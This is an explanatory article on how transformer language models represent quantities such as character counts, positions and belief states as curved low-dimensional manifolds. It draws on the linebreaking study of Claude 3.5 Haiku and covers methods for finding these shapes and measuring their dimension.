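# How transformers represent counts, positions and states: the shape and dimension of their internal manifolds

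## How a transformer keeps track of a running quantity

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A good prediction often depends on a quantity that changes over the text and that no single token contains, such as the number of characters already on the line or which object is now in which place. Researchers have found that a trained model often stores such a quantity as a point on a simple shape, such as a curve or triangle, within a few dimensions of its internal activity. They call this shape a representation manifold.

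Keeping such a record up to date is called state tracking. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write it as $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, where the new state $s_t$ depends on the old state $s_{t-1}$ and the new input $x_t$. For a character count, $f$ adds the length of the new token to the count, or resets the count to zero if the token is a newline. An ordinary program would run $f$ in a loop, once per token, but a transformer has no such loop. Information passes from earlier tokens to later ones only as it moves up through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many updates can build on one another.

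### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research uses the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding. This vector is the initial value of the token's residual stream, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token.

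The residual stream's value at a given token and layer is a vector, which is a point in a high-dimensional space, so it makes sense to ask what shapes these points form. Different layers can store different things in different subspaces, but the number of dimensions is limited. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the layers below the middle of a 50-layer transformer typically have 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of these neurons have to communicate through it.

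The layers come in pairs, an attention layer and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention layer consists of heads that work in parallel, each in a small space of often 64 or 128 dimensions. For a head at token $i$ that looks back at token $j$,

$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual streams of the two tokens, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the head's QK circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the product $W_O W_V$, called its OV circuit, determines what the head copies from them. Each head adds its output to the residual stream independently of the others.

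An MLP processes each token separately. It passes the token's residual stream through a bank of simple nonlinear units (the neurons) and adds the result back to the stream. Computing a running total over several tokens therefore requires attention at some point. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size.

### Explicit and implicit quantities

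Some quantities are supplied to the network directly. Attention by itself ignores word order, so designers usually supply each token's position. According to the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), GPT-2 and GPT-3 have a learned vector for every position. Models of this type add that vector to the token embedding before the first layer (*Attention Needs to Focus*, 2026), so position is in the residual stream from the start.

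PaLM, LLaMA and Gemma use rotary position embedding (RoPE) instead. RoPE rotates the vectors that an attention head compares, each by an angle that depends on its token's position, and adds nothing to the residual stream. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) lists Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3 among the models with RoPE in every attention layer, while Command R7B and SmolLM3 have no position encoding in some layers. Kimi K3 has no explicit position encoding in its global attention layers, which can attend to all of the preceding text. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) presents evidence that models combining such global layers with local or recurrent ones still come to encode the distance between tokens, through the interaction of the two kinds of layer.

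Transformers are not given the number of characters in each token. Each token is represented by an integer that selects a row in the embedding table, and that integer doesn't encode the token's spelling. A token's position in a line gives only a rough estimate of the number of characters so far, because tokens average about 4.5 characters but vary in length. The character count is therefore an implicit variable, meaning that the text determines it but the model has to compute it from what it learned about each token in training.

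### The linebreaking task

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) is the most detailed study of an implicit count. It examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Text with a fixed line width is common in training data (source code, email archives, court rulings), and to predict it well, a model must produce a newline whenever the next word would not fit.

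Gurnee and colleagues use a running example of two short prompts about choosing a chemical element, with lines of at most 50 characters. The unfinished last line of one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", but it needs ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight remain, so the right continuation is a newline. The other prompt gives the atomic number as 50, so the next word should be "tin". By their count, this brings the line to 46 characters, so the model should write the word on the same line.

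To get this right, the model needs:

- the character count of the current line, 42;
- the line width, 50, which it can only infer from earlier lines;
- the difference between them, 8;
- the next word, and how long that word is.

The prompt does not determine the line width exactly. Each finished line gives a lower bound, because its last word fit, and an upper bound, because the next word did not. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have made it 53. The second line has 47, and the next word, "element", would have made it 55. The limit is therefore between 49 and 52 characters. At 52, "aluminum." would just fit on the current line, so a newline is very likely but not certain. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives it a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how close the model comes to the best possible inference from such bounds.

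The systematic tests used ordinary prose, stripped of its newlines and rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. By the third line, the model places newlines correctly with high probability at every width, so it must have some way to represent any count from 1 to 150.

### Probes and sparse features

To find a count among the thousands of numbers in an activation vector, researchers can train a probe, a simple and usually linear model that reads a chosen variable off the activations. A probe can do poorly even when the activations contain the information, because the model may represent it in terms of a different variable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a well-known example, a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy,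 while probes for whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) point out in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that even a probe that scores well shows only which information is present, not whether the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers overwrite part of the activations with values from another input and check whether the prediction changes, a method called activation patching.

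Sparse features let researchers study a model without choosing a variable in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary; a crosscoder does the same across several layers at once. Each direction, together with the detector that switches it on, is a feature, and any one feature is active on few tokens. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder with 10 million features after making little progress with probes and patching alone, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a blend of the current position and the line width.

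On the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues found two active features that seemed to respond to the character count, one at around 35 to 55 characters and the other at around 45 to 65. These ranges are approximate, since the count at that word is 42, slightly below the second range. A feature's tuning curve plots its average activity against the count over many texts. Ten features had smooth tuning curves, each rising and falling over its own stretch of the line, with wider stretches at higher counts. Neighbouring curves overlap, so two features are active at most counts, and their relative strength narrows down the count further than either could alone. Gurnee and colleagues liken these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

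### Beliefs and arrangements

Character counts are ordered, so 42 lies between 41 and 43, and being off by one is a small error. Transformers also track quantities without this structure.

When the text leaves the state uncertain, an observer can at best assign a probability to each possible state. This distribution is called a belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate it with a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1). The process has three hidden states, one for each of these being due next. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each state a probability of one third. If a 0 appears, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as a random one, so the probability is two thirds that the fixed 1 is next and one third that the fixed 0 is. If a 1 then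 appears, the observer knows that the random digit is next, because a random 0 would have been followed by the fixed 0.

Because the three probabilities sum to one, any two determine the third. Every possible belief about this process is therefore a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The set of all distributions over $n$ outcomes is called a simplex, and this triangle is the simplex for $n = 3$.

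In other tasks the inputs determine the state exactly, but the state is one of a finite set with no scale from small to large. The standard example is tracking the order of objects through a series of rearrangements. Five objects have 120 possible orders. Suppose they start as ABCDE. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the instruction 42315 sends the first object to fourth place and the fourth to first, and leaves the others where they are, which gives DBCAE. The instruction 12534 then rearranges the last three objects to give DBAEC. The order of the instructions matters, because applying the same two to ABCDE in reverse order gives EBDAC.

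*Tasklets* (2026), a set of small tests for network architectures, includes the simpler task of keeping a running sum modulo 10, meaning the remainder after dividing the sum by 10. The inputs 2, 7, 5, 9 give the totals 2, 9, 4, 3, and the order of the inputs doesn't affect the final total. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) notes that in tasks of this kind, a language model usually reads a single event correctly but has trouble combining many of them.

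### One direction per concept

Researchers had expected a model to store a concept as one direction in activation space. The idea goes back to 2013, when Mikolov and others found that the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to that between "man" and "woman", which suggested that a single direction represented gender. In 2022, Elhage and others gave the idea its current form, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions. Lee and colleagues list a good deal of support for it. Studies have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the Golden Gate Bridge, the latitude of places and the release dates of books. Latitudes and dates are ordered quantities, so one would expect a character count to lie along a line too, with 1 at one end and 150 at the other.

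The claim that every feature is a single direction now has counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argued that some features have several dimensions. The best-known example is the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. In response, Chris Olah acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the 2022 definition had conflated two claims. The first is that each feature has one dimension. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and a stronger feature is a longer vector. Olah considers the second claim much deeper. A curve can satisfy it, with each point representing a different direction, so a curved count would refute only the first claim.

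A linear probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku's residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. This is consistent with the counts lying on a single line but doesn't establish it, because a linear probe finds a direction along which the count rises steadily and ignores how the points vary in other directions. Similarly, height alone identifies each step of a spiral staircase, even though the steps curve around.

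Gurnee and colleagues also give two reasons why a single line would serve the model badly. The first is resolution. Adjacent counts must lie far enough apart to stand out from the noise, since one character can decide whether a word fits. If each count sits one such step further along a line from zero, the vector for 150 has to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Normalisation makes this worse because it preserves only the angles between vectors. Suppose the rest of the residual stream has a length of 50 steps and is at a right angle to the count direction. The step from 1 to 2 characters then turns the whole vector by about 1.1 degrees, but the step from 149 to 150 turns it by only about 0.12 degrees. A longer line doesn't help, because the directions to all the points on it span at most 180 degrees.

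The other reason is that attention has to compare the character count with the line width. An attention score is a dot product, so if each quantity is a single number along a direction, the score can do little more than multiply them. The product is 2,100 for 42 characters on a line of 50 and 6,000 for 60 characters on a line of 100, although the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 40. The score grows with both numbers and has no peak where they nearly match. This argument seems the weaker of the two, because a head could copy the line width to the current token, where subtracting along one direction is easy. Representing each quantity along a single direction is therefore awkward for attention but still possible.

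At the opposite extreme, each of the 150 counts could have its own direction, orthogonal to all the others. This would use 150 scarce dimensions for one quantity. It would also place 42 no nearer to 43 than to 120, so a small miscount would do as much damage as a large one. Gurnee and colleagues found a representation between these extremes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The counts lie along a curve that winds through a handful of dimensions, and a single number specifies a position on it.

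## How such a manifold is found and its dimension measured

The intrinsic dimension of a shape is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A straight line, a circle and a helix all have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number is enough to locate a point on each. Their embedding dimensions differ. The line has an embedding dimension of 1, the circle has 2, and the helix, with points $(\cos t, \sin t, ct)$ for varying $t$, has 3. A curve can bend into more dimensions, which raises its embedding dimension but leaves its intrinsic dimension at 1.

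*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) formally defines a representation manifold. The definition starts from the set $\mathcal Z$ of values a variable can take and a map $\phi$ from each value to a point in activation space. If $\phi$ is continuous and never sends two values to the same point, the image $\phi(\mathcal Z)$ is a representation manifold. Under mild conditions it has the same topology as $\mathcal Z$, so an interval becomes a curve, a circle becomes a loop and a rectangle becomes a sheet. The variable therefore determines the intrinsic dimension, and only the embedding dimension has to be measured.

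Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model can represent the same count more or less strongly, which changes the length of the vector but not its direction. When strength is included, the points fill a fan-shaped surface extending from the origin, with an intrinsic dimension of 2. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the length as the model's confidence and leave it out when they call the count one-dimensional.

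The word "manifold" also implies more than anyone has checked. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe it as partly a convention and partly a hope. They observe curved, low-dimensional structures on which the activations appear to lie. That these structures meet the strict geometric definition is a working assumption.

### Averaging away everything else

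The activation at a token such as "called" carries the word's identity, its grammar and the topic of the text as well as the character count. The usual way to isolate the count has four steps:

1. Label every token in a large sample with its value of the variable.
2. Average the activations of all tokens that share a value. Each average is a per-value mean.
3. Run principal component analysis (PCA) on the means. PCA finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on.
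4. Count how many of these components it takes to reach a chosen share of the total variance, such as 95%. This is the estimated embedding dimension.

The averaging relies on an assumption that Modell states explicitly, namely that an activation is a sum of separate parts:

$$x = \phi(z) + \eta(\xi).$$

Here $z$ is the count, $\phi(z)$ is its point on the curve, and $\eta(\xi)$ is the contribution of everything else. If everything else is statistically independent of the count, the mean over all tokens with count $z$ is $\phi(z)$ plus a constant that doesn't depend on $z$. PCA begins by subtracting the overall mean, which removes the constant and leaves the curve.

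In wrapped text, the count is only approximately independent of other features of the text. A token's own characters are included in the count, so a token at count 3 has at most three characters, and the means at low counts also reflect short tokens. A count of 140 can occur only where the line width is at least 140, so the means at high counts also reflect wide text.

Gurnee and colleagues applied this procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using their rewrapped prose to average the residual stream at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The first six components account for 95% of the variance of the 150 means. If the means were vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, any six components would account for only 6/149, or 4%. The means trace something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

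The answer of six depends on the 95% threshold. For example, in a ten-turn helix with radius 1 and height 1, the two circular directions each have a variance of about 1/2, and the vertical direction has about 1/12. Two components then hold 92% of the variance, so the helix would look like a flat circle at a threshold of 90% and three-dimensional at 95%. Yet only the third component separates one turn from the next, so a component with little variance can still be essential for telling values apart.

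Gurnee and colleagues report similar figures for two related quantities, token length and the number of characters remaining on the line. The second row of the table comes from classifiers explained below.

| Quantity | Values | Components | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character count, per-value means | 1–150 | 6 | 95% |
| Character count, classifier weights | 1–150 | 6 | 82% |
| Token length | 1–14 | 3 | 70% |
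| Characters remaining | below 40 | 2 | 92% |

Because the components explain different shares of the variance for different quantities, one can't rank the quantities by the number of components alone. Three components leave 30% of the variance in token length unexplained, so its embedding dimension at a 95% threshold would be more than 3, possibly much more. The low figure for characters remaining is more reliable. Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the smaller range of values, which needs fewer dimensions.

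### From the means to single tokens

A plot of per-value means shows a thin curve even if single tokens scatter widely around it. To measure how precisely a single token's activation encodes the count, Gurnee and colleagues trained a classifier with 150 classes, one for each count. It scores each class by the dot product of its weight vector with the activation, then turns the scores into probabilities. After layer 1, its root mean squared error is 5 characters, which is large for this task. In the aluminum prompt, the word needs ten characters and eight remain, a difference of only two. The representation becomes sharper and the curve bends more tightly from layer 0 to layer 3, so the embedding dimension may depend on the layer as well as on the threshold.

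The scatter can also distort the means. Suppose the whole error came from miscounting inside the model, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of about 5 characters. The mean for count 42 would then blend the points for roughly 37 to 47, which rounds off tight bends. A ripple that repeats every 30 characters would keep about 58% of its height and only a third of its variance. This is an extreme case, since some of the error probably comes from other information in the activations, but it suggests that the real curve may bend more, and fill more dimensions, than the curve of means.

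An average can fall where there are no tokens. If tokens at count 30 sat in one place in narrow text and another in wide text, their mean would lie between the two. This could happen in Haiku because some of its count features depend on the line width (discussed below), although nothing suggests that the effect is large.

Neither the classifier's accuracy nor the linear probe's establishes the manifold's shape. The classifier could also work if the representations lay on a straight line, because 150 scores with different slopes and offsets can each be highest in turn along it. The linear probe is also about as accurate as the classifier, since its $R^2$ of 0.985 corresponds to a typical error of roughly 4 characters, if each line width contributes the same amount of text.

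The tuning curves are better evidence that the counts do not lie on a straight line. The detector of a sparse feature computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and outputs zero if the sum is below a threshold. Along a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise or only fall, so each feature's activity would do the same, apart from a stretch where it is zero. Haiku has features that peak in the middle of the range and fall off on both sides, so the counts must lie on a curve that bends.

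Modell turns this kind of reasoning into a method, the Manifold Probe. An ordinary linear probe predicts the value of the variable itself. The Manifold Probe searches among smooth functions $f$ of the variable for the one that a weighted sum of the activations predicts best:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(f(z) - w^\top x - b)^2\big],$$

where $f$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then repeats the search for functions uncorrelated with those already found. On a straight line, the search yields only the value itself, suitably rescaled. On a circle it yields two functions, the cosine and sine of the angle, and on a helix three. A second regression finds the direction in activation space that goes with each function, and together the functions and directions reconstruct the manifold.

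In this approach, the embedding dimension is the number of functions that the probe can predict on held-out data. A component with little variance counts if the probe can read it reliably, which is a more sensible criterion than share of variance. Modell applied the method to the release years of songs, films and books in Llama 2-7b, and found that a linear probe can read many functions of time besides the year, some of them more precisely than the year itself.

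### Ten features for one curve

Gurnee and colleagues found Haiku's ten count features by computing every feature's average activity at each count and keeping those whose activity varied strongly and smoothly with the count. Together the ten features cover counts from 1 to 150. Features for higher counts respond to wider ranges of counts, which has a parallel in biological perception of numbers.

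The features can also be used to check the curve. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone and averaged the results for each count. The new curve follows the original closely, with slight kinks near the ten feature directions. Between the kinks, two or three neighbouring features are active at once, and the point moves from one feature direction to the next as their proportions change.

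Ten directions and smooth paths between them are enough to reproduce all 150 means, which would be surprising if the means were unrelated points. This is a good reason to speak of a curve, even though one can draw a curve through any set of points and cannot look between two neighbouring counts, since no text has 42.5 characters on a line. For a variable with few values, such as the days of the week, the data give much less evidence about what lies between the points.

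If ten features can describe the curve, a hundred could too, each active on a shorter stretch. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worry that large dictionaries may divide manifolds this way. Sparse autoencoders are trained both to reconstruct their input accurately and to keep feature activity low. Four features, one for each direction of each axis, are enough to reconstruct points on a circle. But in a toy experiment, using more features, each covering a shorter arc, lowered the loss slightly, and the improvement continued up to dozens of features.

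These extra features could take up space in the dictionary that would otherwise go to rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ features represent it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts represented grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so the number of concepts per feature falls as the dictionary grows. In their simulation of a case where only the most common concept was a manifold of this type, a dictionary of 100 million features represented just 3 million concepts.

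Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders behave like this, and some of their results suggest otherwise. In the toy experiments above, all points were equally far from the origin. When the distance varied, as it would for a concept represented with varying strength, the loss stopped improving at about $2d$ features for a shape in $d$ dimensions. They also examined Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Very fine tiling should produce many features with nearly identical directions, but they found few.

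A more direct test comes from Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues compared crosscoders with dictionaries of different sizes. The count features had very similar tuning curves in all of them, including how the curves widen. They hypothesize that the start of the line anchors the pattern, because no counts lie below it. It is probably a coincidence that the number of features, ten, is close to the $2d = 12$ that the toy result would give for six dimensions. In the $2d$ solution about half of the features are active at any point, while in Haiku only two or three of the ten are.

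Gurnee and colleagues also saw some features split along another variable. Three features are active at around 20 to 45 characters. One responds at all line widths, another responds more strongly in wide text, and the third responds more strongly near the end of the line. So there is good evidence that features don't tile this curve ever more finely by the count alone, but a dictionary could still contain many features for combinations of the count with other variables.

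The tiling is less tidy in Llama-3.1-8B than in Haiku. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama and measured how many features were needed to reconstruct various manifolds. In principle, the number needed should be about the embedding dimension, but adding features kept improving the reconstructions well beyond that number. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution: many partly redundant features overlap on the same shape. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some features that follow the decade and others that follow the final digit and so recur every ten years. A search for smooth, single-peaked tuning curves would miss the second group. Gurnee and colleagues selected features with smooth profiles, which may partly explain why the tiling is tidier in Haiku, though the ten features they selected are enough to reconstruct the curve.

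### Estimating dimension from distances between points

Other methods estimate the intrinsic dimension without labels or averages. The number of neighbours within a small distance $r$ of a point grows in proportion to $r$ on a curve, $r^2$ on a sheet and $r^d$ on a $d$-dimensional shape. These methods therefore estimate $d$ from the distances between points and their nearest neighbours.

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, use three estimators of this type. The simplest, TwoNN, needs only the distances $T_1$ and $T_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are scattered at random with locally even density, the ratio $\mu = T_2/T_1$ follows the distribution

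$$P(\mu \le m) = 1 - m^{-d} \qquad (m \ge 1).$$

The ratio of a point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours tends to be smaller in higher dimensions. Its median is 2 on a curve and 1.07 in ten dimensions. Fitting the formula for the ratio's distribution to the observed ratios gives an estimate of the dimension $d$. A second estimator averages over more neighbours, and a third, GRIDE, compares more distant ones, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

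Joshi and colleagues applied these estimators to 28 open-weight models, using the activations at the last token of various prompts, mostly multiple-choice questions. Most of the estimates lie between 5 and 37, although the activations have between 768 and 4,096 coordinates. These estimates can't be compared with the 1 or the 6 for Haiku's character count, because they describe the whole cloud of activations from prompts that differ in topic, wording and answer, whereas the count is a single variable. Joshi and colleagues caution that the estimates are noisy.

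Applying TwoNN to the 150 per-value means would not help either. Evenly spaced points on a curve have one neighbour on each side at nearly the same distance, so the ratio of the two distances would be close to 1 and the estimate far too high. Single tokens avoid this problem but bring back the scatter, and at distances smaller than the scatter, TwoNN measures the dimension of the noise.

### Testing a proposed shape

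Researchers who already suspect a particular shape can test it with supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS), a method from Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. They start from a formula for the distances between points on the proposed shape. For dates on a circle, they scale the year to run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two dates is $2\sin(\pi\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the shorter way round from one to the other. The method then looks for a linear projection $W$, usually to three dimensions, in which the activations have these distances $d_{ij}$:

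$$\min_W\ \sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert W(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2 - d_{ij}^2\big)^2 .$$

A score called stress measures the remaining mismatch on held-out data. Comparing the stress of several shapes (a line, a logarithmic line, a circle, separate clusters) shows which fits best. The method can also find shapes that PCA misses because the activations vary more in other directions. A circle fits dates best in most of the models Tiblias and colleagues tested. When they randomly shuffled the labels as a control, the fit was much poorer, so the method does not find its target shape in just any data.

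However, different shapes often get similar scores, so Tiblias and colleagues had to repeat the analysis on many splits of the data and resample it 500 times to rank them. They suggest that models may hold several valid representations of the same quantity. The scores could also be close because a low stress means only that some linear view of the activations has the proposed shape, and a curve with many bends can look like a line from one side and an arc from another. The character count in Haiku would very likely pass as a straight line, because the linear probe provides such a view. SMDS is therefore better at showing that the activations contain a shape than at ruling out a more complicated one.

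### Finding a curve without knowing the variable

All of these methods except the sparse features and the nearest-neighbour estimators require the value of the variable at every token, so the researcher has to know what the variable is, which can be hard to find out. Gurnee and colleagues at first probed for the wrong quantities and looked for a single direction, and they did not expect the model to represent the line width only on newline tokens. Even the sparse features were hard to interpret, because dozens of them seemed vaguely related to newlines. The differences between them became clear only on synthetic text with known line widths.

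One way to automate the search is to group the features that belong to the same manifold. The work that found the circle of weekdays did this by clustering features with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that similar directions are a poor guide when features tile a curve, because even the features for neighbouring stretches need not point in similar directions. They look instead at which features are active together, using a model from statistical physics, the Ising model:

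$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

Here $s_i$ is $+1$ if feature $i$ is active and $-1$ if it is not. The number $h_i$ accounts for how often the feature is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, once the effects of all other features are removed. Features that jointly span a manifold have positive couplings, and features that each cover a separate stretch of it have negative ones. Strong couplings of either sign therefore suggest that the features belong to the same manifold.

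In Llama-3.1-8B this procedure recovered groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group no one had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. These examples are encouraging, but the test that favoured couplings over similar directions covered only three known manifolds with three features each. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround and consider it unreliable, because features that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

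*From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses a mixture of factor analysers to model activation space as a collection of regions, each with its own few directions of variation, instead of using a dictionary of directions. This builds on evidence that the activations of language models span many directions overall but vary in only a few of them near any given point. On a curve like the character count, each region would presumably cover one stretch, much as a sparse feature does. The regions are unlabelled, so a researcher still has to work out which variable changes from one to the next.

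## Why the curves bend and ripple

The character count is a single number, yet its curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku takes up about six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues explain the extra dimensions as a compromise between capacity and resolution. Giving every count its own direction would take up too many dimensions, while putting all the counts along one direction would make neighbouring counts too hard to distinguish. A curve in a few dimensions can separate neighbouring counts while keeping all its vectors the same length, because it keeps turning.

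A simplified case shows how much each dimension adds. Suppose the 150 counts form a closed loop, with neighbours 360/150 = 2.4 degrees apart. On a plain circle, the vectors for neighbouring counts differ by these 2.4 degrees. On the rippled loops derived below, which have an odd number of dimensions $k$, the angle between neighbours is approximately

$$2.4^\circ \times \sqrt{(k^2-1)/12}$$

as long as the result is small. This gives 3.4 degrees in five dimensions, 4.8 in seven and 10.4 in fifteen, so resolution grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. A straight line does worse, because its 149 steps share at most 180 degrees and so average no more than 1.2 degrees each.

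Extra dimensions also let later layers read more functions of the count from the curve. On a straight line, a weighted sum of the coordinates can only rise or fall with the count. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, describe a curve whose coordinates include $z, z^2, \dots, z^p$ for a variable $z$, so a weighted sum can equal any polynomial in $z$ up to degree $p$. The curve needs $p+2$ dimensions because it also has a constant coordinate and one that keeps every vector at length 1.

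### How ringing arises

In Haiku, the similarity between the vectors for two counts falls as the counts get further apart, becomes negative and then rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and found it in the per-value means, the classifier's weight vectors and the directions of the sparse features. Their explanation starts from a toy model in which only neighbours should be alike.

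Suppose $n$ points lie at evenly spaced angles $\theta_i$ around a circle, and we want points $i$ and $j$ to have similarity $f(\theta_i-\theta_j)$, where $f$ is symmetric, with a narrow peak at zero and values near zero elsewhere. For a suitable $f$, vectors with exactly these similarities exist in $n$ dimensions. With only $k$ dimensions, the approximation with the smallest squared error keeps the $k$ eigenvectors of the similarity matrix that have the largest eigenvalues.

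Each row of this matrix is the row above shifted by one place, and any matrix of this kind has sines and cosines as eigenvectors. For every whole number $m$,

$$\sum_j f(\theta_i-\theta_j)\cos m\theta_j = \hat f_m \cos m\theta_i, \qquad \hat f_m=\sum_j f(\theta_j)\cos m\theta_j ,$$

and the same holds with $\sin m\theta$ as the eigenvector. The eigenvalue $\hat f_m$ measures how strongly $f$ contains the wave that repeats $m$ times around the circle. For a smooth, narrow peak, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, and the first few eigenvalues are nearly equal.

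With five dimensions, the approximation keeps the constant ($m=0$) and the sine and cosine for $m=1$ and $m=2$. If their eigenvalues are equal, each point becomes, up to an overall scale,

$$v(\theta) = \big(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin2\theta\big),$$

and the inner product of two points an angle $\theta$ apart is $1+2\cos\theta+2\cos2\theta$.

| Angle between the points | Distance on a loop of 150 counts | Inner product | Cosine similarity |
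|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 72° | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | 37.5 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 104.5° | 43.5 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 75 | 1 | 0.2 |

The similarity falls to zero at 72 degrees, reaches its minimum at about 104 degrees and is positive again on the far side of the circle, although the toy model's target similarity is zero at all these distances. In the full set of waves, the fast ones cancel the slow ones everywhere except near the peak. Without the fast waves, the slow ones are no longer cancelled. Adding dimensions narrows the peak and creates more ripples, but the first dip hardly shrinks, and its cosine similarity levels off at about −0.22.

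The same effect appears as ripples in the curve. The coordinates $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ trace a circle, and adding $\cos2\theta$ as a third coordinate makes the curve rise and fall twice on each trip around it.

The shape of $f$ determines how strongly the similarity rings. If the two waves have weights $a$ and $b$, the inner product is $1+2a\cos\theta+2b\cos2\theta$, and it rises again before 180 degrees only if $b$ is more than a quarter of $a$. Sharper peaks contain more of the second wave, so they ring more, and a broad peak contains too little of it to ring. Haiku follows this pattern. When Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers after each of its first four layers, the peaks became narrower and the rings higher from one layer to the next.

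The real character count has a first and a last value, and Haiku represents high counts more coarsely than low ones, so a Fourier description can't be exact. But it comes close, since Fourier components explain at most 10% less of the curve's variance than the same number of PCA components, which by definition explain as much as possible.

Gurnee and colleagues also produced ripples without Fourier analysis, by simulating 100 particles that can move only on the surface of a six-dimensional sphere. Each particle attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. The particles settle into a rippled loop, and the similarities between them show two rings. Shortening the range of attraction or adding dimensions makes the loop bend more. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, the loop looks like the seam of a baseball, much like the curves that Modell and colleagues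 found for colours, dates and years.

In both toy models, ripples arise when many points have to stay close to their neighbours and away from everything else in only a few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that rippled curves are optimal, but this is true only for the similarities or forces they chose, and neither toy model involves training a language model.

### Sliding the curve along itself

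The Fourier loop has another useful property. For each $m$, the coordinates $\cos m\theta$ and $\sin m\theta$ form a plane, and rotating this plane by an angle $m\alpha$ gives

$$(\cos m\theta,\ \sin m\theta)\ \longmapsto\ \big(\cos m(\theta+\alpha),\ \sin m(\theta+\alpha)\big).$$

Rotating all the planes together, while leaving the constant coordinate unchanged, slides the whole loop along itself, moving every $v(\theta)$ to $v(\theta+\alpha)$. On the loop of 150 counts, adding five characters requires $\alpha$ to be 12 degrees, so the first plane turns by 12 degrees and the second by 24. The same rotation works for every count, so a fixed weight matrix can perform it.

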